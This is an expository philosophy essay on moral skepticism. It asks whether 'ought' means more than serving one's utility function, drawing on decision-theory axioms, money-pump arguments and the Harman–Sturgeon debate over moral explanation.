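# Moral skepticism and whether there is any "ought" beyond maximising one's utility function

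## What the moral skeptic denies

Moral skeptics doubt or deny something that most people take for granted about right and wrong, though skeptics differ on what that is. Their views belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. One version uses terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A utility function describes an agent's pursuit of what it values by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. These skeptics say there is no evidence of a further standard that the agent's values have to meet, so "you ought to" can mean at most "this serves your utility function".

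Suppose Ruth tells her neighbour Sam that he ought to clear the snow from the steps of the old woman across the road. Sam asks by what standard he ought to, if he does not want to. Ruth says that helping is right, and Sam replies that "right" is only another way of saying "ought". She says that the whole street expects it of him, and he replies that he does not mind disappointing them. She says that God commands it, and he asks why God's commands should bind him. When she mentions hell, he allows that it would be a consideration if he believed in it, because he wants to avoid suffering. He goes to clear the steps after Ruth points out that his car is in a ditch and the old woman's son owns the only tow truck in the village.

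Sam does not have to be callous to hold this philosophy. A kinder man who shared it would have gone at once because he cared about the woman, and would have given that as his reason. Sam rejects any reason that does not depend on his own aims, and the dispute is over whether he is entitled to reject all such reasons.

### Kinds of moral skepticism

Moral skeptics deny different things, and one denial does not always imply another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) distinguishes the claim that nobody ever knows a substantive moral belief to be true from the claim that nobody is ever justified in holding one. A skeptic about moral truth goes further and holds that no substantive moral belief is true. A practical moral skeptic denies that there is always reason, or always enough reason, to be moral, without making any claim about moral knowledge or truth.

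Philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires both truth and justification. If so, a skeptic who denies that moral beliefs can be true, or that they can be justified, must also deny moral knowledge. But denying moral knowledge does not require denying moral truth, since a moral belief might be true but held on no good grounds, like a lucky guess. Nor does it require denying justification, since a moral belief might be well grounded but false, like a careful jury's verdict that convicts an innocent man. Practical skepticism is independent of these positions. Sam could admit that he knows it is morally wrong to leave the woman snowed in and still ask why that should matter to him.

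The utility-function skeptic needs an unusually strong form of this practical doubt. Practical skeptics usually deny only that there is always *enough* reason to act morally. Sam holds that there is never any reason to act morally except one that comes from his aims. He can hold this without denying that there are moral truths, because he can treat them like truths about chess. Bishops move diagonally whatever anybody wants, but a person with no interest in playing has no reason to care. But he must deny that morality bears on the *ought simpliciter*, which is what one ought to do full stop, not merely according to morality, prudence or some other standard.

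The skeptic's reason for his denial also counts against norms outside morality, such as prudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral skepticism alone does not entail skepticism about all norms. But if no standard stands above what an agent values, then a young man who cares nothing for his own old age has no reason to save for it. Anyone who wants to doubt morality and keep prudence needs a different argument.

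The skeptic's evidence also falls short of the conclusion. "Nothing in the evidence points to such a standard" is a claim about justification, while "there is no such standard" is a claim about what exists. In *Moral Skepticism*, the philosopher Diego Machuca calls the first kind of skepticism epistemological and the second ontological. He remarks that people who find every moral belief unjustified must still allow that, for all they know, there are moral facts. To reach the ontological conclusion, the skeptic has to add that if there were such a standard, some sign of it would have turned up. This kind of inference is often good. For example, we can infer that a larder without droppings has no rats, because rats leave droppings. It is much less clear whether objective norms would leave any comparable sign.

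A skeptic who cannot defend that extra premise can still fall back on Pyrrhonian skepticism, named after the ancient Greek philosopher Pyrrho. Pyrrhonian skeptics neither assert nor deny that moral knowledge is possible; they suspend judgment. They have a lighter burden of proof than dogmatic skeptics, who must argue for a universal claim that contradicts common sense. But if Sam suspends judgment, he can no longer say that "ought" amounts to *at most* serving his utility function.

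### Is, ought and if

Sam's replies to Ruth rest on a point that philosophers trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Scholars dispute what Hume meant and whether he was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, at least part of his thought was that no set of claims about plain matters of fact entails an evaluative claim. Someone who infers from a man's pain that something bad is happening assumes that pain is bad, which no plain fact entails. Likewise, the facts that the steps are icy, the woman is frail and Sam is strong do not entail that he ought to help her. Ruth needs a further premise that Sam will not grant, perhaps that people ought to help others when they can do so easily.

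Hume's is-ought gap gives the moral skeptic less support than its fame suggests. Hume's point is that no "ought" follows from purely factual premises. A realist can accept this and reply that some normative truths are basic. They rest on no further normative truth and on no one's attitudes, so we shouldn't expect to derive them from anything. The gap also applies to utility functions, because "this serves your utility function" only states a fact about your preferences, and no "ought" follows from that fact alone.

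At the beginning of the twentieth century, G. E. Moore argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether some pleasant thing is good would be as senseless as asking whether it is pleasant. Yet the question is plainly open. The same test can be applied to the skeptic's claim that "ought" *means* "serves your utility function". A vengeful man may see that he wants revenge more than anything else and still ask, without confusion about words, whether he ought to take it. This seems to count against the skeptic's definition, but it does not rule out that "ought" in fact refers to serving one's utility function. Moore's critics replied that one can also intelligibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is.

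The distinction Sam relies on most comes from Immanuel Kant. "You ought to leave now if you want to catch the nine o'clock train" is a hypothetical ought, which holds only while the traveller has that aim. "You ought not to torture a child for amusement" is meant to be a categorical ought, which holds whatever the agent's aims are. Nobody withdraws it on learning that the torturer enjoys torture and wants nothing else. A better test than grammar is whether the speaker would withdraw the statement on learning that the hearer lacks the relevant aim, since people can leave out the "if" clause and just say "you ought to leave now". Ruth did not withdraw hers. Sam accepts the ought about the tow truck, which is hypothetical, and rejects the others.

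Machuca thinks that moral thought is inherently committed to categorical facts, which require people to act in certain ways "irrespective of their desires, aims, or interests". Other philosophers dispute this. The answer matters to the skeptic because it determines whether he is correcting a mistake in what ordinary people say or only telling them what they already meant.

### Five positions

Philosophers have worked out the possible replies to Sam under five main names.

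Realists hold that some normative claims are objectively true, meaning true regardless of what anyone thinks, wants or feels, even on ideal reflection. If they are right, Sam may be mistaken about whether he ought to help, just as he might be mistaken about how deep the snow is. Naturalist realists think moral facts are facts of a familiar kind, such as facts about happiness, while non-naturalists think they are a distinct kind of fact.

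Error theorists, the best known of whom is J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, but hold that there are no such facts. They therefore think Ruth's claim is untrue, much as an atheist thinks it is untrue that God is angry. They do not conclude that Sam is morally *permitted* to stay indoors, because that would also be a moral claim.

Expressivists hold that normative claims express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts. On this view, when Ruth says "you ought to help", she is closer to urging than to reporting. Expressivists have long had difficulty explaining sentences such as "if he ought to help, he ought to bring salt", which a person can assert without having any attitude towards his helping.

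Subjectivists think an agent's reasons depend on what the agent desires or values, or would desire or value on reflection. On this view, Ruth's claim about Sam's reasons is true if helping serves something he cares about, or would care about after thinking it through. On the version that appeals to reflection, Sam can be wrong about his own reasons.

Constructivists hold that a normative claim is true when it follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things. Some, in Kant's tradition, argue that valuing anything commits an agent to morality, while others, such as Sharon Street, think that what follows depends on the values the agent starts with.

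How to classify the utility-function skeptic depends on what ordinary speakers mean by a moral "ought". If they mean it categorically, he is an error theorist about what they say and a subjectivist about what he would put in its place. These views are consistent, but each needs its own defence. If ordinary oughts were hypothetical from the start, he is only a subjectivist, and it is hard to say what he is skeptical about.

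### Which comes first, value or valuing

The disagreement between these positions is largely about the order of explanation. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Later writers asked the same question about morality and God's commands. If God commands what is right because he knows that it is right, then the standard of right is independent of his commands, and they do not explain it. If there is no independent standard, it is puzzling why his commands should have any authority. His power to punish does not give them authority, because being able to enforce a command does not make it legitimate. Sam recognised that hell would have given him a motive, but one that came from his own aims.

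The secular question, which replaces the gods with us, is whether a thing is valuable because we value it or we value it because it is valuable. Valuing here means more than wanting, because it includes thinking the thing is worth caring about. A smoker may want a cigarette without thinking it has any merit.

Subjectivists and most constructivists answer that things are valuable because someone values them. On this view, friendship is valuable because creatures like us care about it, and nothing would matter in a world where nobody cared about anything. The view requires no mysterious facts, but it still faces the old puzzle about authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this puzzle against the view that morality is a human convention, since a convention seems to give us reason to comply only when it is just, reasonable or otherwise good. The same question arises about a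 person's values, because one can ask why a man's valuing cruelty should give him any reason to be cruel.

Realists typically answer that value comes before caring. We care about friendship because it is worth caring about, and we can go wrong by failing to care about what is valuable or by caring about what is not. This fits how valuing feels, since people who love something seldom think that their love makes it good. But realists then have to explain what such value is and how anybody detects it.

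The remaining view is that neither question has an objective answer. Error theorists hold that both halves presuppose objective value and that nothing has it. Expressivists can still say that friendship is valuable, and even that it would be valuable if nobody cared about it, but they are expressing an attitude rather than reporting whether its value depends on people caring about it or the other way round.

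Skeptics like Sam tend to confuse the first of these answers, that things matter to you because you value them, with the last, that nothing matters and agents merely pursue things. Both can sound deflating, but they differ on whether Sam has a real reason to fetch his shovel once he remembers the tow truck. He does on the first answer, while on the last he has only a tendency to fetch it.

### How philosophers divide

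Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, including "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,719 people answered this question, not counting those who skipped it or considered themselves insufficiently familiar with the issue. About 62% accepted or leaned towards realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 13% gave some other answer.

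That is a clear majority against the skeptic's side, and it counts against the idea that educated opinion gave up on moral facts long ago. But it is weak evidence about the facts themselves. Sam doubts that moral convictions track anything, and he will doubt that philosophers' convictions do either. Philosophers also don't claim much of a record of settling such questions. When asked in the survey whether there is any philosophical progress, 47% said "a little", which was the most common answer.

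A further problem is that the question did not define "realism". Machuca notes that even constructivists count as realists in a minimal sense of the word, which requires only that moral claims can be true or false and that some are true. A more detailed PhilPapers question offered five positions and drew 1,024 answers. Naturalist realism was favoured by 32%, non-naturalism by 27%, constructivism by 21%, expressivism by 11% and error theory by 5%, with some respondents choosing more than one. Allowing for the overlap, between 52% and 58% chose some form of realism in the stricter sense.

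Even these realists do not all disagree with Sam about his reasons. A naturalist who identifies rightness with whatever promotes happiness can hold that it would be objectively right for Sam to help, but that a man indifferent to other people's happiness has no reason to do what is right. The headline question was not about whether anyone has reason to be moral regardless of what they want, so we can't tell from the 62% how many of these realists would have sided with Ruth.

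## What a utility function is and what follows from having one

Sam accepts no standard for his acts except his own utility function. Decision theorists now use this term for a function that represents an agent's preferences as numbers. The preferences are the agent's judgments about which of two options is more desirable. Some early utilitarians used "utility" to mean roughly a quantity inside a person, such as pleasure, which he is always trying to increase.

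The simplest utility function only ranks outcomes. If Sam prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Such numbers are useless for comparing gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from a toss between 0 and 5. But if we relabel the 5 as 10, which keeps the same order, the second toss averages 5 and is now the higher of the two.

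To compare gambles, we need numbers that also measure how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that we can find these distances by asking which gambles an agent would accept.

### Four conditions on preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. Sensible people seem to break each one in some cases, even though each sounds modest.

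*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a charity worker can either teach two more people to read or help two more people live to sixty. She may have no view about which is better. She need not think they are equally good either, since she might still have no view if she could teach three people to read instead of two.

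*Transitivity* requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A car buyer might violate it by judging each pair of cars on whichever difference stands out. He prefers the first car to the second because it is faster, the second to the third because it is safer, and the third to the first because it is more beautiful.

*Continuity* requires that, if an agent ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to him as the middle one. Many people think they would break this axiom by refusing any gamble between gaining $10 and dying, however small the chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death. The axiom is harder to defend against someone who holds that nobody may risk killing an innocent, whatever the benefit.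 But nearly everything we do carries some tiny chance of killing someone, so that rule is hard to live by.

*Independence* requires an agent comparing two gambles to ignore whatever they have in common. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais found a famous case in which many people violate it. In one version, somebody draws one of a hundred tickets, and you can have either $2,400 whichever ticket comes up or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the choice becomes a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the second.

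No set of utilities fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0. If a person takes the certain $2,400, then u($2,400) must be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400), so 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). But if she then prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, 0.34 × u($2,400) must be less than 0.33 × u($2,500).

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the theorem guarantees a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Preferences that break any of the axioms have no such function.

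The function is unique up to positive linear rescaling, which means we can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and still represent the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, under further axioms, an agent's preferences also fix how probable he thinks things are.

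### An altruist's utilities

Suppose Nora cares about three outcomes: a stranger's child recovers from an illness, Nora gets a holiday, or nothing happens. She likes the recovery best and nothing happening least, so we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. To place the holiday between them, we ask her what chance of the child recovering, where otherwise nothing happens, would be exactly as good as the holiday. She says 70%, so the utility of the holiday is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

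Now Nora learns that if she gives the holiday money to a hospital, the child will have an 80% chance of recovery, and otherwise nothing will happen. The expected utility of giving is 0.8, which is more than the holiday's 0.7, so she gives up the holiday.

If we use 10u + 5 instead, the recovery has a utility of 15, the holiday 12 and nothing happening 5. Giving the money away now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13, which still beats 12. But we can't say that the recovery is worth some number of times as much to Nora as the holiday, because that ratio changes with the scale. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same. On both scales, the step from the holiday to the recovery is three sevenths of the step from nothing to the holiday.

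We also cannot compare Nora's utilities with anybody else's. Another person might have the same preferences, and therefore the same utility function, but care much less about everything. The theorem provides no common unit for measuring whether the holiday means more to one of them than to the other.

Nora maximises her utility by giving up something she would enjoy for the sake of a child she has never met. Maximising utility is therefore different from being selfish, though people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the confusion to economic models, which often assume selfish preferences. Morris and Ripstein write in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that the interests in the theory are always those of a self, but "they need not be interest in oneself".

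Doing what she most prefers does not make Nora selfish. The preference is hers, but it is for the child to recover, and she would still have it even if she were never to hear the result. If acting on one's own preferences were enough to make a person selfish, everyone who acted deliberately would be selfish, and the word would no longer distinguish Nora from a man who keeps the money.

An agent can care about how he acts as well as what happens afterwards. If Nora hates lying, we can describe one outcome as "the child recovers and I have lied" and give it a lower number than a recovery without a lie. We can represent a sadist's preferences in the same way. So when Sam says that an act serves his utility function, we still don't know whether it benefits him, or whether it is kind or cruel.

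### What it means to say that agents maximise utility

"Agents maximise their utility" can be a description of what agents choose, a requirement that their preferences be coherent, or advice to satisfy those preferences. The skeptic's argument looks stronger than it is when he switches between these meanings without saying so.

Economists often use a utility function to describe an agent's choices. Many of them hold the theory of revealed preference, on which an agent's preferences are his choices, or his dispositions to choose. His preferences are then complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If Sam stays by the fire and spends the evening wishing he had gone out, then on this theory he still preferred to stay.

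On this reading no single choice can break the rule, because we can always give the chosen option a utility of 1 and the others 0. A series of choices need not break it either. Sam can consistently take tea over coffee at nine and coffee over tea at ten, because tea at nine and tea at ten are different outcomes and he may like them differently. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, notes that we can interpret any sequence of trades as maximising some consistent utility function over whole histories of the world, by giving 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what he does and 0 to every other.

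If "you ought to" meant "this maximises your utility" in the descriptive sense, everyone would always do what they ought, even a man who sells his coat in January for a sandwich he does not want. Economists can make the claim that people maximise utility testable by fixing the descriptions of the outcomes beforehand, but then it may be false.

Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, so a person's preferences can conflict. Maximising utility is then a requirement of coherence. Suppose Nora thinks the holiday exactly as good as a 70% chance of the cure, but prefers it to an 80% chance. Her preferences are incoherent because together they rank a 70% chance of something she wants above an 80% chance of it. The theory does not determine which judgment she should change. It also gives no ground for criticising a torturer whose preferences are coherent.

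The skeptic usually intends the advice that you ought to do whatever best satisfies your preferences. *Realism and Rationality* classifies this as a normative claim, along with its refinement that under uncertainty you ought to maximise the *expected* satisfaction of your desires. The advice is easy to confuse with the coherence requirement, because an agent with coherent preferences already prefers the option with the highest expected utility. The two differ when he does not choose what he prefers, as with a smoker who would rather stop but lights another cigarette. They also differ when he asks whether his preferences are worth satisfying. The vengeful man's preferences may be perfectly coherent, but their coherence does not settle whether they are worth satisfying.

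Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support the advice, since they proved only that preferences that meet certain conditions can be represented numerically. *Realism and Rationality* adds that one can apply the same decision theory to other values, such as one's own future welfare or the total welfare of all conscious beings. A realist could even use the numbers to measure how good outcomes really are. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that such a theory could not guide action, because agents cannot use objective betterness in their practical reasoning. That may be a good objection, but it rests on claims about knowledge and action, not on the mathematics.

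The skeptic starts from the premise that agents pursue what they value. This premise is safest as a description, because nothing an agent does could refute it. He concludes that agents ought to serve their utility functions, but that is advice, which an agent can disregard. The premise alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because of the gap Hume identified between "is" and "ought".

### The money pump

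The best-known argument for the coherence requirement appeals to what agents already want. It is meant to show that a person with intransitive preferences will pay to end up where he started.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he would pay one pound to act on each preference, and he holds a ticket to Rome. A travel agent offers to take the ticket back if he pays a pound, and Maurice agrees because he would rather stay at home. The agent then offers him a mountaineering trip for a pound, and he accepts because he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Finally, the agent offers to exchange that trip for a ticket to Rome, again for a pound, and he accepts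 because he prefers Rome to mountaineering. Maurice preferred to make each trade, but he now has the same ticket and three pounds less, and the agent could repeat the process.

Maurice can avoid the cycle of trades if he foresees it. If he ever holds the mountaineering ticket, he will pay to exchange it for Rome. Accepting the mountains therefore means ending up in Rome, which he likes less than home. So he pays one pound to get out of the Rome trip, refuses the mountains and stays at home. This is not irrational, because he has spent the pound on something he prefers.

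Defenders of the argument have devised more elaborate money pumps for agents who look ahead. Carlsmith imagines an agent who responds by making a plan. When he sees that all three options will be available, he picks the one he would choose from the three together and refuses every trade that would take him away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against your present preferences to carry out an old plan seems to defy the idea of a preference. If keeping to plans matters to you, your preferences should already reflect it. Carlsmith does not accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment against one's later preferences, and people do this whenever they keep a promise they regret. But the planner is still exposed to offers he doesn't foresee. Carlsmith's imagined agent estimates that these will cost him little over a lifetime and accepts the loss.

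The money pump also doesn't work against incomplete preferences. The charity worker who cannot compare literacy with longevity has no reason to pay for a swap in either direction, so nobody can use her preferences to lead her round in a circle. She could still end up with a worse programme if she swapped one that teaches three people for the one that helps two live to sixty, and then swapped that for one that teaches two. But her preferences don't compel her to make both swaps, and she can decline the second when she remembers what she gave up. Many philosophers conclude that rationality constrains the preferences a person has but doesn't require them to be complete.

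Avoiding the loss may not be reason enough for Maurice to become coherent. Carlsmith argues that becoming coherent can require a real sacrifice, though defenders of the money pump often speak as if Maurice only had to stop wasting money. To break the cycle, he has to give up one of his three preferences, and all of them are really his. If he cares about each of them more than he cares about three pounds, the prospect of saving three pounds gives him little reason to change. If he wants more money, practising public speaking might help him more than becoming coherent would. The promise of more *utility* would be a stronger argument, but he has no utility function until he becomes coherent, and which one he gets depends on which preference he drops.

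Some arguments for transitivity do not depend on money. Carlsmith describes someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her an apple on heads and a pear on tails, and the second gives her an orange on heads and grapes on tails. She prefers the first, because she likes its prize better however the coin lands. If the prizes in the second toss are switched, so that it gives grapes on heads and an orange on tails, the chance of each prize stays the same, but she now prefers the second toss for the same reason. If only the chances matter to her, she must prefer each toss to the other, which is impossible.

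I find it hard to see how she could go on deliberating in that state, whatever it cost her. 

But she could avoid this conclusion by denying that only the chances of each outcome matter, or that she must prefer an option that is better however the coin lands. The argument will not persuade anyone who cares as little about those principles as about transitivity.

### Whether the axioms exclude anything

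Maurice can also defend himself by saying that his preferences were never intransitive. Staying at home is cowardly when someone has offered him a mountaineering trip, he explains, but merely quiet when the alternative is Rome, so the two are different outcomes. His real ranking has no cycle. It puts a quiet stay at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and a cowardly stay at home last. He can also explain why he paid the travel agent. The offer of the mountaineering trip turned his quiet weekend into a cowardly one, and he paid to escape that loss.

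Redescribing the options is often the right response. Mamou cites Amartya Sen's case of a guest whose friend offers her two pieces of fruit and will eat the one she leaves. She takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes the small apple over the large one. Nobody would call her irrational. Taking the larger of two apples is rude in a way that taking an apple instead of an orange is not, and she cares about the difference.

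But anyone can use this defence. If we may always include the rejected alternative in the description of an outcome, then "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are always different outcomes, so no set of choices between pairs can form a cycle and transitivity rules nothing out. The same defence works for the people in Allais's case, because winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than ordinarily winning nothing.

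Broome used this problem against a position close to the skeptic's. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think rationality permits any preferences at all, from moderate Humeans, who agree that no preference is irrational on its own but think some combinations are, such as intransitive ones. A skeptic who rejects every standard above an agent's values but still expects those values to be coherent is a moderate Humean.

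Broome argues that this position is unstable. To stop transitivity from becoming empty, we have to limit redescription. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any description, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no rational ground for a preference. Either way, we have to say that some differences are not worth caring about, and that a person who prefers one outcome to another because of such a difference is irrational, however well the preference fits with his others. The moderate Humean denies this, so Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

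The skeptic's best reply is that the descriptions are limited by what the agent *does* care about, not by what he ought to care about. According to Mamou, James Dreier made a similar reply. If Maurice really minds looking like a coward, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or if the supposed cowardice means nothing to him, they are irrational. Dreier tested this by asking how Maurice would rank mountaineering against staying at home if there were nothing cowardly about staying. Mamou thinks this test sometimes gives the wrong answer, because the special feature may belong to a different pair of options, but he agrees that a moderate Humean can resist Broome. In his view, decision theory presupposes a description that contains everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't settle whether he is right to find it relevant.

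This reply seems to save the moderate Humean from outright contradiction, but a skeptic who accepts it can no longer identify preferences with choices. Maurice makes the same choices whether he fears looking like a coward or has just failed to notice the cycle, so there must be a further fact about what he cares about. The reply also makes the coherence requirement oddly weak. A man who sincerely cared about every difference between one choice and another could choose as erratically as he liked without violating transitivity. Most of us would think something was wrong with him, but to say so we would need the kind of claim that Broome had in mind.

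### People without utility functions

Real people often break the axioms when outcomes are described in ordinary ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that critics began to question expected utility as an account of human choice in the mid-twentieth century, and that psychologists and economists challenged it with a large body of experiments from the mid-1960s onwards. People who see that their answers in Allais's case conflict with independence often want to keep them, and some philosophers think they are entitled to. This makes it harder for the skeptic to dismiss all the violations as errors, like mistakes in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory fits all rational preferences, along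 with infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, and imprecise probabilities.

Whether you have a single utility function, and whether it determines your preferences, depends on which axiom you break. In Lara Buchak's theory for people with Allais's preferences, outcomes still have utilities, but the agent also has an attitude to risk, which affects how much a possible outcome contributes to the value of a gamble. The utilities alone then do not determine what such a person prefers. The charity worker with gaps in her preferences has no single utility function. Decision theorists may represent her preferences by a set of utility functions, some ranking literacy higher and some longevity, and when these disagree there may be no answer to which option serves her best. If Maurice's preferences really are cyclic, no utility function represents them.

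Such people may not already have a utility function that would emerge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith compares this supposed function to a tree hiding inside a seed. Maurice might drop different preferences depending on how he reflects, and his present state may not determine which of the resulting functions is already his.

The skeptic can still give advice in easy cases. In Carlsmith's example, a man stabs a pencil into his own eye on a dare, and we can see that he has made a mistake without giving him a consistent utility function. Sam doesn't need one either to know that he wants his car out of the ditch more than he minds shovelling snow. But suppose he has to choose between caring for his father and taking a job abroad, and can neither rank the two nor call them equal. If "you ought to" means at most "this serves your utility function", there may be nothing he ought to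 do.

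## Whether there is evidence for objective moral facts

Even if Sam has no settled utility function, he can still say that nobody has shown him any other standard. Skeptics who say this usually have science in mind. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what happens in laboratories. Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, once oxygen explained burning better. The skeptic thinks that moral facts should have to earn belief in the same way, and that they can't:

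1. We have reason to believe in facts of a certain kind only if they help to explain something we observe.
2. Objective moral facts do not help to explain anything we observe.
3. So we have no reason to believe in objective moral facts.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that there are no such facts, but it would be enough to let Sam ignore Ruth.

### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman made the best-known case for the second premise in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave trails of vapour, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and thinks that this is wrong. Neither has to work it out. Both rely on what they already believe, as all observers do. Nobody could see children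 burning a cat without knowing something about children, cats and fire. Harman therefore does not object that the witness needs a moral outlook to see the act as wrong.

The two thoughts have different kinds of explanation. The physicist thought of a proton partly because of his training, but it is also reasonable to assume that a proton went through the chamber and made the trail. If his training would have produced the thought without any proton, the thought would not be evidence for one. To explain the witness's thought, we need to mention the children, the petrol and the cat, as well as the witness's moral sensibility, which she may owe to her upbringing. We do not seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong.

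A moral principle may still explain why the act is wrong. If causing needless suffering is wrong, then burning the cat is wrong. But this does not explain why the witness *thinks* the act is wrong, and her thinking so is the event we observe. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat because it was wrong, so that its wrongness led to what she saw. He replies that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, and they could have acted on that belief even if it was false.

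Mathematics resembles morality in that neither numbers nor wrongness can affect our eyes. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Harman finds no similar role for purely moral assumptions.

He does not conclude that there are no moral facts, because he thinks the first premise is too strong. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we believe in them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Similarly, we may be able to explain how people see colours by citing only surfaces, light and nerves, but things could still be coloured, because facts about colour could consist of those other facts. The skeptic should therefore require only that facts either explain something we observe or reduce to facts that do.

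Harman still thinks the case for moral facts is weaker than the case for averages or colours. We know exactly how to calculate an average, but nobody has given a comparably precise definition of wrongness. We have no precise reduction of colours either, but in practice we keep using them in explanations. For example, we say that a yellow cloth looks green because the light is blue. He thinks it is always more accurate to explain something by citing people's moral views than by citing moral facts.

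### Whether moral facts explain anything

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people use moral facts to explain things all the time. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2022) presents this as a direct denial of Harman's contrast between science and ethics. One of Sturgeon's examples is a historian's explanation that Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer, behaved poorly during the rescue of snowbound settlers because he was no good. Another is that Hitler's moral depravity helps explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews.

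Sturgeon's test, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have obtained, and we could have explained it equally well, had the assumption been false. By this test, Hitler's depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered the extermination, because he would not have ordered it if he had not been depraved. The wrongness of what the children did to the cat is likewise relevant to explaining the witness's judgment. For their act not to have been wrong, something else about it would have had to be different. If they had been pouring water on a cat that was already on fire, for example, the witness would not have thought they were doing wrong.

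But this test is too easy to pass. To apply it, Sturgeon provisionally grants that moral facts exist and looks for events that they would explain. Suppose we likewise assume that some people are bewitched, and that in Martha's village the bewitched are the people who have fits. Then if Martha had not been bewitched, she would not have had a fit. This is not evidence for witchcraft, because a brain disorder explains the fit without it. Similarly, the skeptic thinks that Hitler's hatred, ambition and indifference to suffering explain his orders, whether or not we add that these traits are depraved.

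Naturalist realists can answer that depravity consists entirely of such traits. Heat and the motion of molecules can both explain why a kettle boils, because the heat *is* the motion of molecules. *Moral Explanations* gives the example of a historian who says that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. A skeptic would instead cite the slaves' misery and other people's belief that slavery was unjust. But if the injustice of slavery consists partly in keeping people in misery for the benefit of others, anyone who cites the misery is already citing part of the injustice.

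So the second premise depends on whether moral facts reduce to natural ones. Harman thinks they plausibly do for many ordinary uses of "good" and "ought". A good watch keeps accurate time, a heart ought to pump steadily, and a thief ought to wear gloves. These are facts about functions, roles and interests, and we can check them. The account is much harder to extend to the case of a doctor who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man and sharing out his organs. Most people judge that she ought not to, but the patients' interests conflict with the healthy man's, and it isn't clear which natural fact makes the judgment true. Naturalists can reasonably ask for more time, since facts may be real even when nobody can define them exactly, but they have not yet produced the reduction.

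Even a successful reduction of moral facts to natural facts might not trouble Sam, who can treat moral facts like the rules of chess. He can agree that Hitler was depraved, and that this explains a great deal, but still deny that it gives people who don't care about morality any reason to be different. Boston Review illustrates the difficulty with a dropped stone, which has no obligation to fall and has done nothing wrong if it doesn't. The naturalist has to show why people who don't care about moral facts are still obliged to act on them, or accept that they aren't.

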